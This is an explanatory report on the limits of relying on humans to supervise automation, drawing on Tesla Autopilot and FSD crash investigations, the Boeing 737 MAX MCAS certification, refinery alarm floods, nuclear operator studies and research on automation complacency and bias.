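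The NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on Autopilot. It also said that Tesla had not limited Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and that NHTSA had not developed a way to check whether manufacturers set such limits.

### Two agencies, two questions

NHTSA had also investigated the Williston crash, in an inquiry covering 43,781 cars, and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It agreed that the Williston car had neither warned the driver nor braked. But emergency braking of that period was built to prevent rear-end collisions, so in NHTSA's view the system had performed as designed. The NTSB examined whether the design suited the way people used it. Both agencies could be right, because a system can meet its specification and still be unsafe with a typical driver. Much the same was true of MCAS, which followed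 its logic correctly in both MAX crashes.

Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said of the Williston crash that the system "gave far too much leeway to the driver". Fortune (2019) also reports that Tesla responded to the Culver City findings by saying its cars remind drivers to stay attentive and block Autopilot when drivers ignore the warnings. The data from these crashes make that a weak defense. The Williston and Culver City drivers each touched the wheel often enough to keep Autopilot on, and the Delray Beach driver crashed before ignoring a warning could have had any consequence. Tesla did shorten the time before a warning in 2016 and changed the warnings again in a later recall.

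The drivers' inattention still contributed heavily to these crashes. Especially at Williston and Mountain View, a driver who was looking ahead would very probably have had time to act. But inattention alone does not explain why the cars kept going, or why they sped up in Culver City and Mountain View. An inattentive driver in an ordinary car has to keep steering, and usually notices fairly soon if the car starts to drift. With Autopilot on, the car stays in its lane, so the driver gets no such reminder until a situation arises that the software cannot handle.

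### The Key Largo crash and the Benavides verdict

The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. A jury, however, had to assign fault for an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Model S with Autopilot on ran through a T-intersection, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

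Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. He had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control, so the car would not have braked by itself. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. AutoGuide's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD* mentions the combined $329 million verdict, but Tesla's share was about $243 million because it owed only a third of the compensatory damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

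The verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when the driver was distracted and pressing the accelerator. The percentages are a legal judgment and do not measure how much each party contributed to the crash in an engineering sense.

### FSD and traffic violations

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas equipped with FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In most of the reports, the car either entered an intersection against a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic.

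Many of the reports are owners' complaints, which are allegations. The crash reports that manufacturers must file are better evidence. Six of these describe a Tesla with FSD on that drove into an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely, then set off again while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault in how the software handled that site. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

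These errors are harder for a driver to catch than the ones at Williston and Delray Beach. A driver who is watching the road can see a truck that the car has missed, but it is much harder to anticipate that their own car, waiting properly at a red light, is about to drive off. NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD's unexpected moves "forestall the driver's supervision", meaning they happen too suddenly for even an attentive person to stop them. If so, better driver monitoring would not be enough to prevent such crashes.

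In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to assess, for every crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from the manufacturer and four media reports. The request also called for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, that included what the software had detected, what it planned to do, what it showed the driver, and how the driver steered and braked. This information would separate the car's errors from the driver's much more precisely than a count of crashes can.

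Tesla asked for more time, saying that its keyword search had produced thousands of unrelated records and that 8,313 still needed checking by hand. NHTSA extended the deadline for those answers to February 23, 2026. The investigation was still a preliminary evaluation in March, and NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded or closed it since. The agency must move to an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). It began such an analysis in March for the separate investigation into poor visibility, which covers 3.2 million cars.

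### The fatal crashes reported in 2026

News outlets reported several more deaths in 2026 in crashes where Tesla's driver assistance was on or the driver said it was. In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's own data confirm driver assistance was engaged. On August 22, a Model Y in Vineland, New Jersey, left the highway, crossed the grass median, struck a tree and hit an SUV head-on, killing its driver, Phillip Eastman. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three further cases.

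"Engaged" in these reports means only that a Level 2 system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, explains that a NHTSA order requires manufacturers to report any fatal crash that meets this condition. A car traveling at 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so the driver may have switched the system off or overridden it well before the collision. Even if the system was still on, that does not establish that the software caused the crash or could have prevented it.

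The first account of a crash can be misleading. On June 19, a Model 3 in Katy, Texas, left the road at high speed and drove through the wall of a brick house, killing Martha Avila, who was inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance. A Tesla vice president replied that the driver had been pressing the accelerator and kept pressing it after the crash. The NTSB later found that he had pushed the pedal all the way down, which overrode the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding makes a software error a much less likely explanation, although it does not show why he pressed the pedal.

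Police reports can mislead in the other direction. After the Vineland crash, the New Jersey State Police said that the driver had lost control, and no news report mentioned driver assistance. Tesla's report to NHTSA listed the system's status as "Verified Engaged". Either the driver or the software could have steered the car off the road, and neither account shows which one did.

Lambert's headline on the Vineland crash leaves open whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD. Detailed data from the car could settle this, but the public has only redacted federal records for the 2026 crashes. After the Williston crash, Tesla gave the NTSB records of 53 variables, including speed, steering angle, braking and whether the car had detected a vehicle ahead. Investigators had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the data because no commercial tool could read it.

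## Counting on a person to respond in time

Boeing knew before the MAX entered service that MCAS could move the stabilizer when it should not. It accepted the hazard because it expected pilots to notice the unwanted trim from the turning trim wheel, the heavier control column and the dropping nose, and to correct it immediately. If the trim continued, Boeing expected them to recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow a memorized procedure. The failure would then add some work for the pilots and somewhat reduce the safety margin, so Boeing classified it as "major", two classes below catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, and that these assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

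The rating determined how well the rest of the system had to be protected. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing did not consider the hazard serious enough to require redundant features such as a second sensor. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS had no single point of failure because the trained pilot was part of the system. A person can be a reasonable backup, but the designer needs evidence of how often the person will succeed, as with any other backup.

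### What Boeing tested

Boeing tested its assumptions in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would and watching how pilots responded. It did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, because it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement whatever its cause. On a real flight, a false reading would also set off the stick shaker and warnings that the speed and altitude displays disagreed.

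The simulator pilots therefore had one problem with fairly clear symptoms, while the accident crews had several. The first signs those crews saw pointed to a stall or bad airspeed readings, well before the trim began to move. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had never evaluated how the combined alerts would affect which procedure a crew chose. Even the Lion Air crew that landed safely worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, conflicting altitude readings and a runaway stabilizer.

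The simulator was also unsuitable for testing the next step, trimming by hand after switching off the motor. When members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried it in 2019, they found that its manual trim wheel did not reproduce the forces on the real one, so a pilot using it could not have discovered how hard trimming by hand might be.

One early test should have raised doubts about the assumption that pilots would respond quickly. In November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about two pilots who had faced runaway trim during a tight turn in the simulator. One, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switches and judged the result catastrophic because the aircraft's excessive speed could not be controlled. The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow and raise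 the hazard rating to catastrophic. The faster pilot replied that more analysis was needed, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

Boeing rated the failure in that maneuver as hazardous, provided that pilots were trained to recognize it and worked as a team. Boeing recorded the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about it.

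This run shows that a professional test pilot could miss the four-second mark, even without the alarms that a real sensor failure would have caused. It was a single run by one pilot, in a maneuver that airliners rarely make, and it tested MCAS before Boeing gave the system more authority, so it does not show how often airline pilots would fail in an ordinary climb. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, which is very critical of Boeing, but on this point it relies on Boeing's own documents.

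A second warning came in June 2016, when a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim. Engineers discussed what a faulty sensor might do, and one thought it was not a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could eventually leave the aircraft badly out of trim. Boeing decided no redesign was necessary. After the Lion Air crash, it told the FAA that it had considered repeated activations no worse than a single one. That assumption holds only if the pilot fully reverses each movement, which the pilots on both accident flights did not always do.

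### Where the four seconds came from

FAA guidance for flight tests often allows a pilot one second to recognize a failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move slightly more than one degree, and Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome that much movement. But a full MCAS command of 2.5 degrees took a little over nine seconds, so a pilot who needed 10 seconds to respond would have to counter the full 2.5 degrees.

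The guidance on response times was written for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. It has them wait before recovering to keep the test realistic. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to be using the same delays to predict the behavior of airline pilots, who are not expecting a failure. It could find no studies to support the figures. The three-second delay appears in guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

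Measured response times are often longer, and they vary greatly with the situation. The table compares the flight-test guidance with several examples from a review for the FAA by Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*.

| Situation | Response time |
|---|---|
| Flight-test guidance | 4 seconds |
| Alert requiring immediate action, in simulator studies from the early 1980s | 8 to 11 seconds |
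| Order from a collision-avoidance system, in an early simulator study | 1 to 7 seconds |
| The same kind of order after a 40-second caution, with several orders per session | Under 2 seconds on average |
| Autopilot unexpectedly levels the aircraft during a descent | 18 seconds on average for the 7 of 16 pilots who understood what was happening |
| NTSB's allowance for the crew that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009 to recognize the damage and choose a course of action | 35 seconds |

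Pilots responded fastest when they were warned of what was coming. In the autopilot experiment, all of the pilots responded correctly once they had a cue that their input conflicted with the automation. They came from a French aerospace school and their experience varied widely, so their response times may not apply to airline crews. But the result suggests that explaining a conflict can help more than adding another alarm.

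Assuming 11 seconds instead of four would be safer, but it would still be a guess about a particular failure. Cardosi and colleagues conclude that no valid method can reliably predict how pilots will behave in service, and that simulator results should be treated as the best case. Choosing the pilots for a test is also difficult. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, a paper from an association of aircraft manufacturers, says that industry guidance lacks detailed criteria for selecting a representative group.

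### What the rating implied about crews

The limits for each severity class make it possible to calculate how reliable the pilots had to be. If an MCAS failure becomes a catastrophe whenever the crew fails to respond correctly, the crew's chance of failing can be no more than the catastrophic limit divided by the major limit:

(1 in 1,000,000,000) ÷ (1 in 100,000) = 1 in 10,000.

The next table shows what happens if crews are less reliable than that, assuming the fault occurs as often as a major rating allows and the fleet flies 3 million hours a year.

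| Crews fail to recover | Catastrophes per flight hour | Catastrophes in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in more than 300 years |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 about every 3 years |
| 1 time in 10 | 1 in a million | 3 a year |

Boeing did not have to state or defend the figure of 1 in 10,000. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond appropriately, provided that the design minimized crew errors. According to the NTSB, the FAA and the industry recognized in 2002 that they had no way to estimate the probability of human error in operating a particular design, but they continued to use a classification system that depended on that probability.

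The standard was even looser for the rarer flight conditions in which Boeing rated the failure hazardous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had multiplied the probability of the fault by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions. The fault itself could then occur once in 10,000 hours, ten times as often as the major rating allowed, and still meet the hazardous limit of 1 in 10 million. The panel said this multiplication was not the industry's standard way of showing compliance.

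After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's December 2018 risk analysis assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would not respond properly. It predicted that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life, or about one every two years. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, expected by July 2019. Yet the assumed failure rate was already 100 times higher than a major rating could support. With a failure rate of 1 in 10, the same calculation would have predicted about 150 crashes.

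Of the three crews known to have faced the fault, two lost control. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, but they make a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 very implausible. At that rate, the chance of exactly two failures in three flights would be about 3 in 100 million. Even if another 100 crews had faced the fault and recovered without anyone reporting it, the chance of two failures would be only about 1 in 19,000.

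### Crews do rescue failing aircraft

There is a reasonable argument for relying on pilots. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's top safety official, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that what the agency learned after the Lion Air crash had not raised serious concerns for him, because the cockpit was designed on the assumption that pilots would intervene. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticized Boeing's assumptions but credited human abilities with aviation's safety record, then about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew landed the plane with the same faulty sensor and software that brought down the next flight.

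That flight is good evidence that people should remain able to intervene, but it gives little support to Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. The crew needed more than three minutes, even with an extra pilot in the cockpit. They survived partly because they kept reversing the trim while they worked out what was wrong.

Successful rescues also cannot show that crews fail as rarely as the rating required. Demonstrating a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 surprise tests with no failures, more than any manufacturer could run with airline crews. A designer can still count pilots as an extra safeguard, but should rely on them much less and make up the difference with equipment.

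### What the FAA has changed

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Two asked it to require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond quickly and correctly. One of these covered the MAX and the other covered all other US-certified airliners. Where pilots might respond differently, the manufacturer should improve the design, procedures or training. A third recommendation asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators. Two more called for reliable methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for rules requiring the use of those methods. The last two concerned diagnostic tools that would show a crew which of several simultaneous problems to deal with first.

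According to FAA slides (2021), a certification law that Congress passed in 2020 requires realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. The agency was then starting a review of research on response times to alerts. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose new information that would materially change a safety assessment they have submitted, as the FAA's *N 8110.120* explains. That rule would make it harder for a company to keep a result like that of the 2012 simulator test to itself. The FAA's current guidance on failure ratings, *AC 25.1309 1B*, also has a section on justifying assumptions.

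Progress on the response times has been slow. Broderick reports in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to issue revised guidance by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether the agency met that target.

The changes to the MAX are more definite. The FAA (2026) approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after reviewing its human factors and requiring improvements to its flight-control software and crew alerts. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) covers upgrades that Congress made a condition of flying the MAX, including a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the approval of the larger MAX 10 on October 20, 2026, triggered those requirements across the fleet. Once the upgrades are installed, pilots facing a false reading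 will be able to silence the stick shaker. This removes a major distraction but does not show how quickly they will find the right procedure.

### Alarm floods in process plants

The process industries assume that people fail much more often. Under the international standard IEC 61511, when an alarm comes through a plant's ordinary control system, the owner can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from that system, including the operator's response. In effect, the owner must assume that the response fails at least 1 time in 10. The MAX rating implied a failure rate 1,000 times lower, even though a pilot may have seconds to act and a plant operator often has 10 minutes or more.

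Suppose a control fault would overfill a vessel once in 10 years if nobody intervened. Counting on an operator to answer an alarm reduces this to once in 100 years. If the owner's target is once in 10,000 years, other safeguards, such as a separate shutdown system that closes the inlet valve, must reduce the risk by another factor of 100. Better training may help the operator, but it cannot justify leaving out the shutdown system.

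The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994, shows why the limit is sensible. An electrical storm disturbed the plant that morning, and operators spent several hours trying to stabilize it. A valve that should have been draining a distillation column was closed, although the control system showed it as open. The column filled, and liquid eventually overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A corroded pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, none of them seriously.

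In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two control-room operators received 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which investigated, found that 87% of the plant's 2,040 alarms were set as high priority, although many only provided information. The operators had no easy way to pick out the few that mattered. As on the MAX, each alarm might have been useful on its own, but together they made the problem harder to recognize.

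The false valve reading, the corroded pipe and an earlier modification to the flare system contributed to the accident along with the alarms, and an operator might have misread the situation even with few alarms. But one disturbance did set off many alarms, and safety depended on people working out the right response to them, which is the same condition that undermined Boeing's assumption. The Health and Safety Executive recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator answering a control-system alarm.

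The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, later published guidance recommending an average of no more than one alarm every 10 minutes in normal operation, and no more than 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset. The Milford Haven operators received more than 25 times the recommended limit for an upset. Plants can reduce the number of alarms by removing those that require no action and suppressing those that follow from an earlier one.

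These limits come largely from industry experience and from what operators say they can manage. They address the overload, but a plant can meet them without knowing how often its operators would respond correctly to a particular alarm. The cap on credit for operators is more dependable because it does not require an accurate prediction of their behavior.

### Timed operator actions in nuclear plants

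Nuclear regulators have gone further by asking plant owners to show that operators can act in time. Several countries also try to avoid the need for hurried action. In German plants, for example, automatic systems are designed to handle an accident for the first 30 minutes without help from operators.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has guidance for cases in which a fault disables a digital protection system and operators must take over. The plant's owner first calculates how much time is available before the plant reaches an unsafe condition. It then estimates how long the crew needs to detect the problem, diagnose it and complete the necessary actions, and shows that enough time is left over for delays and errors. Finally, it tests the estimate with operating crews in a full simulator. Boeing ran no comparable test of its four-second assumption with airline crews and the full set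 of alarms.

Such demonstrations are much better evidence than an assumed reaction time, but their results depend heavily on the scenario. The International HRA Empirical Study, which the commission helped organize, examined this at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen licensed crews had to identify and isolate a leaking steam generator. In the standard version, nearly all finished within the study's 20-minute limit. In a harder version, another failure hid the radiation readings that normally reveal such a leak, and about half of the crews failed to finish within 25 minutes.

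The crews were trained for this type of accident and had written procedures, but the loss of the signs they normally used to recognize it slowed them down. A utility that counts on its operators to stop a faulty automated action should therefore test them with misleading readings and the accompanying alarms, without telling them which failure to expect. Even a successful test would justify only limited reliance on the operators, because a few crews in a simulator cannot demonstrate a very low failure rate.

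## Supervising automation that rarely fails

The crews in the Halden simulator could expect trouble, because simulator sessions usually include some. People who supervise automation at work seldom have that advantage. The system can be right for weeks or years, and they learn that checking it rarely turns up a problem. The NTSB cited the driver's overreliance on Autopilot in all four of the Tesla crashes described earlier. The lesson about supervision comes mainly from those crashes, because the MAX pilots never came to trust MCAS and fought it almost from the moment it activated.

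### Four problems that are easy to confuse

Automation complacency means checking a system less than before when it has been reliable. A grid operator who used to compare the load forecast with meter readings every hour and now does so once a shift is complacent in this sense, even if the forecast is never wrong.

Automation bias means following a system's output despite contrary evidence, as when an operator closes a valve on the software's advice even though a gauge shows it should stay open. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the term more broadly to cover both errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the automation raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. Many omissions could equally count as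 complacency, since someone who has stopped checking may not have seen any contrary evidence.

Loss of situation awareness means no longer knowing what state the plant is in or where it is heading. It can affect operators who are alert and watching the screen if the screen does not show what the automation is doing. Manual skill fades over months or years, and operators may not notice the loss until they have to take over from the automation.

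These problems need different remedies. An alarm can bring back an operator's attention, but it cannot restore a skill or supply half an hour of missing background.

### The jobs that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, explains why these problems tend to occur together. Bainbridge argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the rest to the operators. Operators then have to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and long periods of normal running make them worse at both.

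Laboratory research had already shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but then somebody must notice when the alarms stop working. Plants often tried to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

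Checking a computer's decisions is even harder. The owner installed the computer because it could weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so the operator cannot repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new target by hand, they make few adjustments and it settles smoothly. Operators who are out of practice make the process swing above and below the target, and then cannot easily tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Operators who take over suddenly from automation also have no time to learn what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The automation may also have hidden the fault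 by compensating for it until it no longer could.

She worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on operators who had learned their skills on manual ones, and that later generations would not have those skills. Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for a similar loss of skill. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognizing an instrument failure. This suggests that utility operators need to practice diagnosis as well as operating the controls.

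### Monitoring in the laboratory

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) describes the best-known experiments on complacency. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulation while software watched the engine gauges and corrected abnormal readings. The volunteers were supposed to catch the abnormal readings that the software missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every 10 minutes for others.

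Volunteers whose software varied caught 82% of its misses, while those whose software was consistent caught only 33%. In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all of the misses in both conditions. So people are probably capable of monitoring, but in the first experiment they had several things to do and gave less attention to the one that seemed to be under control, which is often a sensible way to divide one's time.

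The volunteers were not professional pilots, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that experts become complacent too, and that simple practice does not prevent it. Even the more reliable version of the software missed one abnormal reading in eight, which no utility would accept. Real failures are much rarer and therefore probably harder to catch.

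*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments to see what happens as automation takes over more of a task. With more automation, people generally performed better and had less work in normal conditions, but they had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely to appear when a system moved from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it.

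That boundary matters for the tools that utilities are now developing. EPRI's alarm assistant crossed it when the latest version began to suggest actions. The meta-analysis gives a reason to test that version as a new kind of tool, even if the change looks small.

### What drivers do with their eyes and hands

Drivers behave much as the laboratory work would predict. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded Tesla owners on ordinary trips and studied 290 times a driver switched Autopilot off. *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (Morando, Gershon, Mehler and colleagues, 2021) reports that the drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on than after they had taken over, and did not make up for it with longer looks ahead.

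The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and MIT studied how drivers' behavior changes over time. Ten of the volunteers drove a Volvo with a similar system for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Once used to the system, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without it.

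In 2024, IIHS published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within a few seconds, often by nudging the wheel. Warnings that escalated because the driver was slow to respond fell by 64% after the first week. This shows that the drivers learned to satisfy the system, not that they paid more attention to the road.

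These are small groups of volunteers who knew researchers were recording them, so the exact figures may not hold for drivers in general. The change over a month still matters to anyone planning a control-room trial of automation, because a trial of a few days could miss it.

### The Autopilot investigation and the recall

NHTSA began its largest investigation of Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas using it repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at earlier crash scenes. The investigation also covered how the cars monitored their drivers (NHTSA, 2024). The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024.

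Investigators reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), divides the other 467 into three groups. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least slow down for. In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road. In the remaining 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

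The last group is an example of lost situation awareness. Turning the wheel firmly enough canceled automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car held its speed while nobody was steering. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after automatic steering switched off.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes, the ones with enough data to measure this.

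| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82% of the 135 incidents with suitable data, the drivers either did not brake or began braking less than a second before impact, even though they had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was "an industry outlier" because it combined a weak check on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and usable in many places. It also criticized the name Autopilot, and the automatic steering for resisting drivers' adjustments and then switching off. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer briefly and then resumed.

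These figures cover only crashes and leave out drivers who looked up in time, so they cannot show how often supervision fails. In the crashes, supervision seldom failed for lack of time, so the problem differed from the one the 737 MAX pilots faced.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Autopilot-equipped car it had sold in the United States. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis, according to Electrek (2024), but agreed to add warnings. A software update enlarged the warnings on some models, made checks stricter just after a driver switched Autopilot on and near traffic lights and stop signs, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. A new setting addressed the accidental shutoffs by turning off the cruise control along with the steering, but owners of existing cars had to find it in a menu and enable it.

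On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars in the first few months. *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) reports that the agency's test center compared cars before and after the update with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

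The test result is a serious criticism, although it applies only to cars whose camera cannot see the driver. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence, because a crash count means little without the distance driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison. It also asked whether Tesla had tested the changes on human participants.

The update is now installed in 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Autopilot was still under investigation when the agency opened its separate FSD inquiry in October 2025, according to CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software*, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion since. It is therefore still unclear, nearly three years after the recall, whether it made drivers more attentive.

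### Hands on the wheel or eyes on the road

A torque sensor in the steering column detects force on the wheel, so it can miss a driver who is reading a phone with one hand on the wheel. It can also warn an attentive driver whose grip is too light. Some drivers found Tesla's version easy to fool, according to AgriNews (2023). A camera aimed at the driver's face tracks attention more closely. In tests published in 2022 by AAA, the US motorists' association, systems with cameras warned distracted drivers about 50 seconds sooner than systems that relied on the wheel.

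Cameras did not prevent two fatal crashes in early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways as long as they watch the road. In both crashes, a Mustang Mach-E traveling at more than 70 mph at night hit a stationary car. One person died in San Antonio and two died in Philadelphia. Each time, a vehicle ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stationary car, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

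NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) explains how Ford's driver monitoring failed. A brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer, and the San Antonio driver, who was probably using the navigation screen, kept glancing up too briefly to see the car ahead. In Philadelphia, the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. That driver was also impaired by alcohol and going about 27 mph over the limit, so better monitoring might not have prevented the crash.

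Ford's timer, much like Tesla's, accepted a brief action as proof of attention, and drivers could perform that action without being attentive. The NTSB wants Ford to add up short distractions over a longer period and to recognize when a driver is looking at a phone. It also wants US performance standards for driver monitoring, and noted that IIHS and Euro NCAP already have stricter tests. The evidence so far supports using cameras to detect distraction sooner, but there is weaker evidence that they reduce crashes.

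Clicking to confirm that one has read a recommendation is the control-room equivalent of touching the wheel. A utility that counts these clicks may learn no more about its operators' attention than it did from the old logbooks. It would learn more by checking whether operators opened the readings the recommendation was based on.

### Operators who receive automated advice

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers recorded how many of the relevant readings each participant examined before accepting the software's advice. Eventually, the software gave a wrong diagnosis.

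Participants generally checked less than they needed to, and those who followed the wrong advice had usually checked least. Some people who checked too little still avoided the error, so complacency did not always lead to bias. Participants whose training included software failures checked significantly more, although not always enough. Of the remedies tested, such training is one of the most promising for utilities, but a laboratory simulation cannot show whether the effect would last through years on the job.

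Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested experienced nuclear operators in a realistic simulator with different amounts of automation. They did not find the pattern from the 2014 meta-analysis, in which more automation helps until something fails and then makes things worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the effect. The dispute is unresolved, so the evidence does not justify assuming either that figures from student volunteers apply unchanged to licensed operators or that licensed operators are immune.

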